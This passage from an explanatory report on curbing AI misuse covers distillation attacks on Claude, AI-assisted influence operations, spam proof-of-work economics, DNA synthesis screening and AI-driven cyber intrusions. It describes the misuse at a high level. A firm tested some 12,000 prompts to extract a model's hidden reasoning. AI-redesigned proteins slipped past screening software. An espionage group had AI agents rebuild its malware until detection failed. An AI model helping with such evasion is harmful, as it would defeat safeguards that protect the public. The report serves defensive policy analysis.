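A company can also collect a model's answers without writing the questions. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved some of the exchanges for training. One customer, whom Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, asked what they thought was Moonshot's model to analyze surveillance footage of a single person.

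Volume is harder to recognize when real customers write the requests for their own reasons, because the requests are as varied as honest traffic. A monitor looking for thousands of similar questions might find very few. According to Anthropic, SenseTime didn't even have to send requests, because it bought conversations from data vendors, who got them from services that stood between users and Claude and kept copies. This method still required a great many exchanges, but other people had paid for them.

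Anthropic acts against whole networks of accounts and uses classifiers trained to recognize attempts to extract a model's abilities. It also tries to make each answer less useful for training a copy, so that an attacker needs more answers. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full version, and since Fable 5.1, new API accounts cannot alter the earlier parts of a conversation on which that reasoning depends. Most honest users lose little from these changes.

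Copying a model needs volume, but finding a request that works needs only one success. One company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different way of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Blocking 99% of the test requests would still have left about 120 to choose from. Once the company had a request that worked, the campaign could be detected only by its volume.

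### How many people influence campaigns reach

Covert propaganda also seems to depend on volume, and AI has made text almost free to produce. But a campaign still needs people to read the text. According to KQED, Ben Nimmo of OpenAI said in 2024 that AI let propagandists produce more but did not solve their main problem, distribution.

An example in OpenAI's February 2026 report shows how much distribution matters. An operator linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, posted by different accounts. One got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827. The tweets differed, so this was not a controlled experiment, but OpenAI reasonably concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI.

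OpenAI rates influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity on one platform that does not spread) to 6. None of the first five campaigns it reported scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Several of the campaigns it reported in 2026 did score above 2.

| Campaign | Reported | Rating | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
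| Chinese comments on US data centers and tariffs | June | 1 | Little or no engagement with most posts |
| Russian promotion of a supposed think tank | August | Low 3 | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers |
| Content for the Rybar network | February | High 3 | Some accounts with large followings, but no mainstream news coverage |
| Defense of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | February | Low 4 | Few reactions on Facebook, but articles on Argentinian news sites |
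| Russian commentary on African politics | February | Low 4 | Little impact on social media, but articles on African news sites |
| Iranian articles by fake journalists | October | 4 | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Russian front organization in Latin America | October | 5 | Fact-checks and official denials |

The Chinese campaigns produced comments in bulk, but almost nobody responded, and OpenAI found no evidence that they had shifted public opinion. The campaign against Japan's prime minister also drew little attention. OpenAI found YouTube videos with fewer than ten views, and the most popular meme it found on the art-sharing site Pixiv had 108 views. According to the operator's status report, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

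The think tank in the August report was the International Burke Institute, which claimed on its website to be based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of the 36 articles checked on the site had been copied from elsewhere. The institute published an angry statement disputing coverage of the report, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

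OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes the two October cases, which relied much less on social media posts. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered their articles to news outlets. An average of only six or seven of these articles appeared each month between July 2025 and October 2026. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

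The Russian operators ran a front organization called the Social Research Center and recruited people in Latin America, who apparently did not know who they were working for. These recruits, rather than ChatGPT, produced much of the center's published research. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia, a fake recording claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

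These campaigns reached more people through other people's existing audiences than others did by posting more. A limit on ChatGPT requests would hardly have affected them, since writing a few articles a month takes very little AI use. It would mostly have hindered the campaigns that nobody was reading. Editors who check whether a journalist exists and platforms that remove fake accounts control access to an audience, which is scarcer than AI-written text.

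The ratings are limited evidence because they are OpenAI's own judgments of campaigns it caught, and they measure how far a message spread rather than whether anyone believed it. An official denial shows that a government took a rumor seriously, but not how many people changed their minds. DiResta (2026) says in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it remains an open question whether AI-assisted campaigns influence public opinion.

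Fraud also depends on distribution. In its February report, OpenAI described a Cambodian romance scam that found targets in Indonesia through paid social media ads, and judged that scammers' success depends strongly on how they reach people, regardless of how much AI they use. An advertising platform that rejected those ads could have stopped the scammers from finding victims without having to evaluate their chat messages.

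### A small price on every email

Spammers can make money even though most recipients ignore them, because sending another email costs almost nothing. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a puzzle that took some processing time before sending each email. A person sending a few emails would barely notice, but a spammer sending millions would need many computers.

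In Hashcash, the best-known system of this kind, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address and the time with a number, then changes the number until a standard calculation gives a result that starts with enough zeros. This takes many attempts, but the recipient can check the answer with one calculation. Each solution works for only one recipient, so a spammer cannot reuse it for others. Such schemes are called *proof of work*.

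Requiring computers to solve puzzles before sending email avoided charging people money. In slides for a 2004 talk, Laurie and Clayton estimated that charging one cent per email would cost $91 billion a year. They then worked out how hard the puzzles would have to be.

They first treated spam as a business. A spammer's computer had to earn about $2 a day to cover its running costs and the spammer's pay. At the usual price of 0.005 cents per email, that meant sending 40,000 emails a day. If each email required a puzzle that took 2.2 seconds to solve, the computer could send only about 39,300.

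But spammers could raise their prices. They had once charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents per email, and at that price they needed to send only 2,000 a day. With a 0.003% response rate, an advertiser would pay about $33 for each sale. Someone selling fake medicines could still afford that, because they cost $2.50 to make and sold for $59.95. To keep spammers below 2,000 emails a day, each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to solve.

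An average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists. Spammers would buy fast computers, while other people would use the ones they had. Even with puzzles designed to reduce the difference, a slow computer took four times as long as a fast one. A limit of 2,000 emails a day for spammers would therefore limit ordinary users with slow computers to about 500, only about eight times the average.

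Spammers also had access to other people's computers. If they controlled a million of them, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would require limiting each computer to 250 emails a day. Each puzzle would then have to take almost six minutes, and the limit would be only about four times what an average honest user sent.

Some legitimate users send far more email than average. Laurie and Clayton examined a day of email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The two limits would have prevented 0.6–1.6% of them from sending some of their legitimate email that day. Many people switched on their computers only when they wanted to send something, so the researchers also looked at hourly limits, which would have affected 5–13%. The puzzles would have disrupted honest users without stopping the most profitable spam.

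Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers made the scheme unusable, according to CircleID. Bill Gates promised in 2004 that spam would disappear by 2006. In *Why SPAM exists in 2017*, Clayton (2017) recalled that Gates had expected a scheme of this kind to work, but wrote that it could not because "the bad guys have more resources to hand than the good guys".

### Do limits and prices work better for AI?

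The same objection applies to a uniform limit on AI requests. Laurie and Clayton wanted spammers to need many thousands of times as much capacity as ordinary users, but found a difference of only four to eight times. Some of the accounts that copied Claude sent no more requests than an ordinary user might. The Moonshot accounts averaged six a day, and a person using Claude at work could easily send more.

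A higher price has a similar problem. An extra 10 cents per exchange would have added about $15 million to the cost of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. It would also cost an honest business that made 10,000 exchanges a day an extra $365,000 a year. The business might well give up first, because the copier would have to spend much more to develop the same abilities independently. An attacker using a stolen API key would make someone else pay, much as spammers would have used other people's computers to solve their puzzles.

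Uniform prices should work better against misuse with thin profit margins, as long as attackers have to pay them. A spammer earning 0.005 cents per message could not afford to have a model write each one for a tenth of a cent. But the spammer could generate one message and send it to a million people, so the price would barely matter. The dating-app studio needed a new reply for each conversation, so a higher price would have hurt it more, but it would also have hurt every honest companion app.

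AI companies can choose a limit for each account. The designers of email puzzles lacked this advantage because email had no central operator that could set different terms for different senders. CircleID describes a later proposal by two researchers, Camp and Liu, that combined puzzles with senders' reputations. They noted that a computer sending email for the first time was at least 95% likely to be sending spam. A system could therefore demand much more work from newcomers than from senders with a good record.

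An AI company could give new accounts a low usage limit and raise it as customers build up a record or verify their identity. Someone trying to copy the model would then have to keep thousands of accounts running for weeks before they became useful, and a mass ban would destroy much more of that investment. New customers with a legitimate need for high volume would have to wait or prove who they were. Established customers' API keys would also become more attractive to thieves.

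## Obtaining biological materials

Limits on how much someone can use a model do little against an attacker who needs only a few answers and does the rest of the work in a laboratory. To carry out a biological attack, that person would also need biological material, equipment, somewhere to work and enough hands-on skill to follow the instructions, none of which information alone provides.

A plan fails if any one of these requirements is missing, so if they are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances of meeting each one. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of finding correct instructions, a 20% chance of getting the materials and a 5% chance of doing the laboratory work successfully. The overall chance is then 0.2%. A model that always gave correct instructions would raise it to 1%. Halving the chance of getting the materials would then lower it to 0.5%, whether the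 instructions came from a model, a textbook or a colleague.

These figures are only illustrative, and a model might also help with the laboratory work, for example by explaining why an experiment failed. Researchers have tried to measure how much difference such help makes.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

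For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory. Taken together, their tasks resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. They received safety training and a short course on using AI models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. They also had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

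Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The models made no significant difference to this main result, though they seemed to help with parts of the work. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

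The low success rate in both groups is more striking than the difference between them. Although participants had a stocked laboratory and could try each task as often as they liked, 144 of the 153 did not complete the core tasks. This is good evidence that practical work is a serious barrier for beginners. But some tasks were easier than the researchers expected. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a skill people traditionally learn from a mentor.

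Some of the difficulty also came from the models, which often gave incorrect sequences or recommended the wrong supplies, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Better models could fix these errors without novices becoming more skilled. Other skills may be easier to learn by watching, since both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial cannot show how much AI helps novices today. Hong and colleagues designed it on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. It also used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and companies have since released much more capable ones, including Claude Fable 5. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an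 estimate of the worst case.

In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately instead of combining them into one project. The models' safety classifiers were also switched off, so they cannot explain the low success rate. The trial tested what novices could do with materials already supplied, so it did not test the step that controls on materials address.

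### What happens to a DNA order

Scientists routinely order DNA by sending a company a genetic sequence as text. The company makes the DNA and ships it to them. *Synthesis screening* means checking these orders, and the customers who place them, before making the DNA.

Software first compares the order with *sequences of concern*, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The UK's guidance also asks customers to declare these sequences and show a legitimate use for them, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

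The supplier then considers the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent standards largely agree on what to check. Suppliers should verify every customer's identity. When an order contains a sequence of concern, such as part of a dangerous virus, they should also verify that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for the DNA. Most customers therefore face only the identity check.

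A specialist reviews flagged orders, because a vaccine developer may need the same sequence as an attacker. The specialist can ask for more evidence, such as confirmation from the customer's institution, before the supplier fills, refuses or reports the order.

A new US policy will make reporting more systematic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). The organizations that run the screening software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve and keep records for at least eight years.

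A DNA supplier has several advantages over an AI classifier. It knows who placed the order and where to send it, and it can take time to investigate before shipping. A chatbot user can reword a refused request, but a customer whose order raises suspicion may have already given the supplier a verified name and delivery address, and the supplier can contact the police.

### Where screening has failed

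Suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for decades, with some notable failures. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate vetting in 2006. More recently, *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (IFP, 2026) describes how its team ordered a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome and had it shipped to a shared office with no questions asked, though the address alone could have prompted one. A fragment is far from a working virus, and a few orders are not enough to estimate how often screening fails.

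Screening software has also missed dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. In tests that Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, thousands of the redesigned versions passed undetected.

The team then helped develop and deploy updated software. In a second trial, the software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering website. The designs were computer predictions, so it is unclear whether the proteins the software missed would have worked if made.

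The fix was encouraging because many suppliers can use the same screening software, so one update can protect all of them. *The Paraphrase Project*, a page about the research, says the team worked with four DNA synthesis companies. However, the software needed updating because AI design tools had improved, and it will probably need updating again.

A follow-up study gave four of the updated tools a harder test. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports that two performed robustly without further changes and that the other two improved after upgrades. The study confirmed that the tools were effective but called for new methods to keep up with AI. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (The Scientist, 2026), an opinion article, argues that future software should predict what a sequence does instead of only checking whether it resembles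 something known.

Better screening software helps only if suppliers use it. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) reports that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen voluntarily and account for most of the world's gene synthesis capacity. But *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening.

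These findings are compatible if a few large companies make most of the DNA. The share of capacity shows how much ordinary trade is screened, but the number of suppliers that do not screen matters more for stopping an attacker. Very few banks would serve spammers, but there may be hundreds of DNA suppliers that do not screen. The true number could be lower, because some may screen without saying so publicly.

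### What the law requires in late 2026

As of December 2026, no general law in the United States or United Kingdom requires every supplier to screen every order, and the European Union has no such rule for its whole market.

| | Binding | Voluntary | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Restrictions on regulated and export-controlled sequences; a purchasing rule for federally funded life scientists, in full force from October 2027 | Wider screening of orders from private customers | Bills to cover the whole market |
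| European Union | No EU-wide duty to screen; national rules differ or do not exist | Screening under industry or international standards | A proposed Biotech Act |
| United Kingdom | Existing laws on particular dangerous agents | Government screening guidance from October 2024 | Possible legislation |

US law bars suppliers from providing certain regulated or export-controlled sequences to unauthorized people, regardless of who pays for the order. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* notes that suppliers therefore have to do at least some screening to comply.

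Rules on broader screening have been conditions of federal research funding. A 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that met basic standards, but it relied mainly on suppliers to declare that they did. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months late.

A new policy requires federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines from approved suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set screening standards and test whether screeners meet them, instead of relying on their word. Health officials will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred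 from new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution.

Private buyers are exempt, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Many suppliers may screen all customers anyway to avoid running two systems, but NTI points out that companies with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also change the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding that the government has not guaranteed.

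Congress could close the gap with the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in January that would require the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the bill would cover every supplier selling to US customers and include audits and tests that try to defeat the screening. A House bill, H.R. 10197, is also pending. If neither bill passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce them.

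The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025, partly because national screening rules differed or did not exist. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, a law firm's summary, says the proposal would require screening and reporting of orders for certain high-risk products and would also cover machines that make DNA. The proposal had not become law by mid-2026, and according to Arthur Cox's *Bridging the Gap*, full negotiations between the EU's institutions had not begun.

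The UK's guidance applies to suppliers and users nationwide but is not itself binding. In August 2026, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that ministers were considering legislation. One option was to amend existing laws to require suppliers to verify that their customers are legitimate. A UK cost-benefit study estimated that screening provides about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. This supports a legal duty, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed chance of a rare catastrophe.

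An international standard for screening has existed since 2024, but countries do not have to adopt it. Hopkins suggests that US rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep selling to American customers. Visa and Mastercard influenced distant banks in a similar way. The rules would give suppliers with many US customers a strong reason to screen, but would not put pressure on suppliers that do not need the American market.

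### How hard the step is to avoid

The questions about payment in the spam trade also apply to DNA suppliers, starting with whether an attacker needs one at all.

Some biological attacks do not require synthetic DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that the new US policy on synthetic DNA leaves other routes to dangerous pathogens open, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026). Screening makes one route harder, and its value depends partly on how well other controls block the rest.

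State laboratories are the clearest exception. A laboratory that already holds a pathogen does not need to order its DNA, and one that does order can often show that it is a real institution with a plausible research purpose. Screening might reveal an unusual purchase by a group like the bird flu researchers in Anthropic's report, but it could not stop them from using any samples they already had.

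The number of alternative suppliers matters more for someone without access to a laboratory's collection. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) set a goal for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity projects and helped fund the Hong trial. Meeting the goal could still leave up to 140 of 700 suppliers that do not screen.

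Sentinel wants policies and public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This uncertainty can deter them, because choosing the wrong supplier may lead to a police report. It also makes it harder for outsiders to judge progress, since publishing a complete list of suppliers that do not screen would help attackers.

The spam researchers could safely publish what they learned about the banks. Similar evidence about DNA suppliers would be useful to regulators, but publishing it in detail could be dangerous. Government tests like those NIST plans could provide some of this evidence, if officials share enough of the results for the public to know whether screening works.

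Suppliers also have mixed incentives, as registrars did in the spam trade, because skipping screening can save money and time. According to the new US policy, responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards. Hovde and colleagues argue that uniform rules would remove this disadvantage, and note that smaller companies can use free screening tools.

### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

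A *benchtop synthesizer* makes DNA in its owner's laboratory, so the owner does not have to order it from a company that might refuse.

The manufacturer can still check the buyer. James Diggans, who worked on the Wittmann study, explained in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that US policy encouraged equipment makers to screen customers much as DNA suppliers do. But a manufacturer that checks the buyer at the time of sale learns little about what the machine will make several years later, or who will use it.

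The 2026 US policy goes further by requiring machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized. NIST must approve the conditions for any limited offline use. The authorization requirement would subject each job to a check similar to an outside supplier's, without making researchers wait for a delivery.

But the rule covers only new machines, and laboratories already have many older ones. Wang reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but does not require it. Monrad and colleagues consider securing these machines necessary for screening to succeed, but say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works on it full-time.

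Screening still has some value despite the existing machines. An attacker would need access to a machine and the skill to use what it made, and buying or borrowing one leaves more evidence than opening an AI account. But as machines become more common, screening only mail orders will cover a smaller share of the DNA people make.

### Controls that work with any AI model

The best argument for physical controls, and for other safeguards outside the AI company, is that they work no matter which model an attacker used. A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order even if the customer defeated a model's safeguards or learned what to order from a textbook.

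AI companies support this approach. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping in the US, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. AI companies benefit if other industries do more to prevent misuse. But the letter was also signed by leaders of companies that make DNA, which would have to do the screening. Those companies have a commercial reason too, since a rule for everyone would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks.

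However, AI can weaken physical controls. Wittmann and colleagues showed that AI-redesigned versions of proteins could pass screening that recognized the originals. Monrad and colleagues warn that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate without updates, and that advances in laboratory methods mean screening only longer DNA orders is now insufficient. They remain optimistic about better screening but say they would give it lower priority if it became less effective.

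Sentinel is therefore starting a program on other parts of the supply chain, beginning with physical materials (including live pathogens), automated laboratories, and companies that do laboratory work for customers. Some of these services matter because they could provide skills that a customer lacks. The Hong trial gave participants supplies but not expert help, so its low success rate would be a poor guide to what someone could do if a professional laboratory did the work.

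Gronvall accepts that screening is necessary but calls it only one of many measures. She would put more resources into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defenses against pandemics. These defenses also protect people from natural outbreaks and from attackers who never order DNA, including states. They can reduce the harm after an outbreak begins, though they may come too late for the first people infected.

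Controls on AI models and on materials can also reinforce each other. An AI company may notice months of suspicious research before anyone places an order, and a supplier may notice a dangerous order from someone whose AI use looked ordinary. If each independently stopped half of attempts, together they would stop three quarters. They would stop fewer if both relied on the same credentials. For example, a university that vouches for a researcher's access to an AI model might also vouch for their DNA order, so an insider with harmful aims could pass both checks.

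## Breaking into computer systems

A biological attack requires materials that an AI model cannot supply, but breaking into a computer system mostly takes skill and time, and a model can reduce the need for both. If AI makes a difficult step easy, a safeguard that relied on the difficulty stops working, even though attackers still have to take the step.

### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists often describe an intrusion using the Cyberattack Chain, a seven-stage model from the defense company Lockheed Martin. Attackers study the target, prepare their tools and deliver them, perhaps by email. They exploit a weakness to get in, install software that preserves their access, and control that software from outside. Finally, they carry out their goal, such as stealing data. Real attacks can skip stages. For example, someone with a stolen password may be able to log in without malware.

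*MITRE ATT&CK* is a more detailed catalog of what real attackers have done. It lists 14 goals, called tactics, and the techniques attackers use to achieve each one. Gaining access is a tactic, and sending a deceptive email is one technique for it. The catalog lets investigators describe very different attacks in the same terms.

One tactic is *lateral movement*, which means going from the first computer an attacker controls to others in the same network. Attackers often need to do this because the first computer they reach rarely holds what they want.

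### What attackers asked Claude to do

Guru and colleagues used this catalog to classify what the 832 accounts in their study had done before Anthropic banned them. They recorded 13,873 actions across all 14 tactics. The table shows how many accounts used Claude for some of the main activities.

| Activity | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
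| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare tools, and few used it to make decisions inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted a high score as well. This may partly reflect how the score is calculated. It counts the possible consequences of an attack, and someone already moving through a network is closer to doing damage than someone still writing malware.

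The share of accounts with medium or higher risk scores rose from 33% to 56%. Better detection may explain part of this rise, but what the accounts were used for also changed. Looking for user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common, while phishing fell by 8.6%, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

Skill made surprisingly little difference to how many techniques attackers used. The least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues note that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have suggested an experienced, well-funded group.

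The study covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught, and only what they did with Claude. Someone who had Claude write malware may have moved through the victim's network by hand or with another model, so the figure of 54 does not show how many attackers moved laterally. Lateral movement can also look like ordinary administration, which may make it harder to detect than malware.

The findings therefore don't establish that lateral movement was too hard for AI, and Anthropic's September 2026 report suggests that it wasn't. In most of the cyber operations the report describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. These cases show what some attackers can do, but they were unusually notable and may not be typical.

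### A Russian group that kept rebuilding its tools

One of those cases concerns the Russian-speaking espionage group that targeted more than 20 organizations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and says its own evidence is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage operation.

Groups like this traditionally built their own tools and used them until security companies learned to recognize them. Skilled people then had to spend time building new ones, much as people in the spam trade had to replace a bank account when they lost one.

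GTG-20006 used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its tools and to automatically rebuild any detected tool until the products no longer recognized it. Anthropic says this "inverted the cost back onto defenders."

If defenders spend one day on a new detection and attackers then need ten days to replace the tool, the defenders can easily keep up. If AI can rebuild the tool in an hour, each day of defensive work delays the attackers by only an hour. The attackers still need a working tool, but losing one hardly matters, so the tool becomes easy to replace, like a spammer's domain name and unlike a spammer's bank account.

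Anthropic does not report how long the rebuilding took or how often it succeeded. It says only that capable attackers can "at least in theory" outpace new detections. This warning applies mainly to static detections, which recognize a particular piece of software. The group copied entire mailboxes, and an email provider could notice unusually large exports whatever software the attackers used.

GTG-20006 could replace its tools more easily than its targets. A spy who wants a particular ministry's correspondence has fewer alternatives than a criminal, who can try another company if the first break-in fails. The group still found indirect routes by compromising at least three companies that run hotel WiFi, which let it reach guests connected to Ukraine. A well-defended ministry can therefore remain exposed through businesses its staff use when they travel.

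AI may also be making unknown software flaws easier to find. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose automated research on network equipment produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. Finding a single new flaw has traditionally taken experts months. Some of the findings may not have been usable, but the group was attempting work that used to require a specialist team.

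### Measuring which steps AI makes cheaper

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a way to track these changes. They argue that AI's main danger in this field is that it makes stages of an attack that used to be slow, expensive or difficult far quicker, cheaper or easier.

Their method has four steps:

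1. Choose a set of typical attacks. They settled on seven kinds after examining over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.
2. Find each attack's *bottlenecks*, the stages that are hardest for the attacker. They used records of past intrusions and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage.
3. Test whether a model can do the work at those stages.
4. Combine the results to estimate how much the model would reduce the cost of the whole attack.

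A step that takes attackers a long time is not necessarily one they have to take. Writing malware may be slow, but an attacker who can buy it or log in with a stolen password doesn't need to write it. The framework shows where AI would save attackers the most effort, but defenders still have to determine whether attackers can avoid that step.

How much AI speeds up an attack depends on how long every step takes. Suppose an attack takes 200 hours: 20 to study the target, 100 to find a weakness, 60 to prepare tools and 20 to work inside the network. If AI cuts the time for preparing tools by 90%, the attack still takes 146 hours. If it also cuts the time for finding a weakness by 90%, the total falls to 56 hours.

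If AI cuts an attack from 200 hours of work to about 56, a defense that adds 40 hours of work inside the network increases the total by 71%, compared with 20% for the original attack. Defenders gain most by adding work that AI cannot yet do quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly suggest judging defenses by the costs they impose on attackers who use AI.

The researchers acknowledge that estimates of these costs are subjective and depend on the circumstances. Their test results also became outdated quickly. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, solved 11 of 50 challenges, including only one of the 12 hardest. It did best at avoiding detection, succeeding 40% of the time, and worst at exploiting software flaws, at about 6%. Its mistakes included simple command errors and retrying approaches that had already failed.

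### A hardened network that two models defeated

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested much more capable models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a weakly defended one. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

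By December, AISI had built a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of their target in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

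The models devised new methods as they went, which no model had done in AISI's earlier test networks. This is strong evidence that AI can do work that once took an expert, but weaker evidence that the models could break into a well-run company. The test network was small, lacked some protections and the latest software updates, and had no security staff watching for the models or responding to them. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, although real networks contain mistakes too.

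AISI switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the test, so the low cost is what an attacker would pay if those safeguards failed completely, not what they would pay with the models as OpenAI offers them.

### What good security still prevents

The attacks investigators have seen so far are much less inventive. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers combined software designed for testing an organization's defenses with cheap open models or access from resellers. One such tool was reportedly used in a compromise of the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

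The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This includes fixing known flaws, protecting login details and using "zero trust" systems, which check users and devices even inside the network. AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, so a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found in minutes.

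*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina. The attacker gave an AI agent the target and very few instructions, and the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. The weakness was a familiar kind, but the attacker needed little knowledge of how to find it.

Even capable models often break into systems by simple means. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, in most cases through basic methods such as reusing exposed login details.

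AI-assisted attacks are also noisy, because the software tries many things in quick succession. That gives defenders a good chance to detect them, but the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. If they are, detection will become harder even if attackers keep exploiting the same weaknesses.

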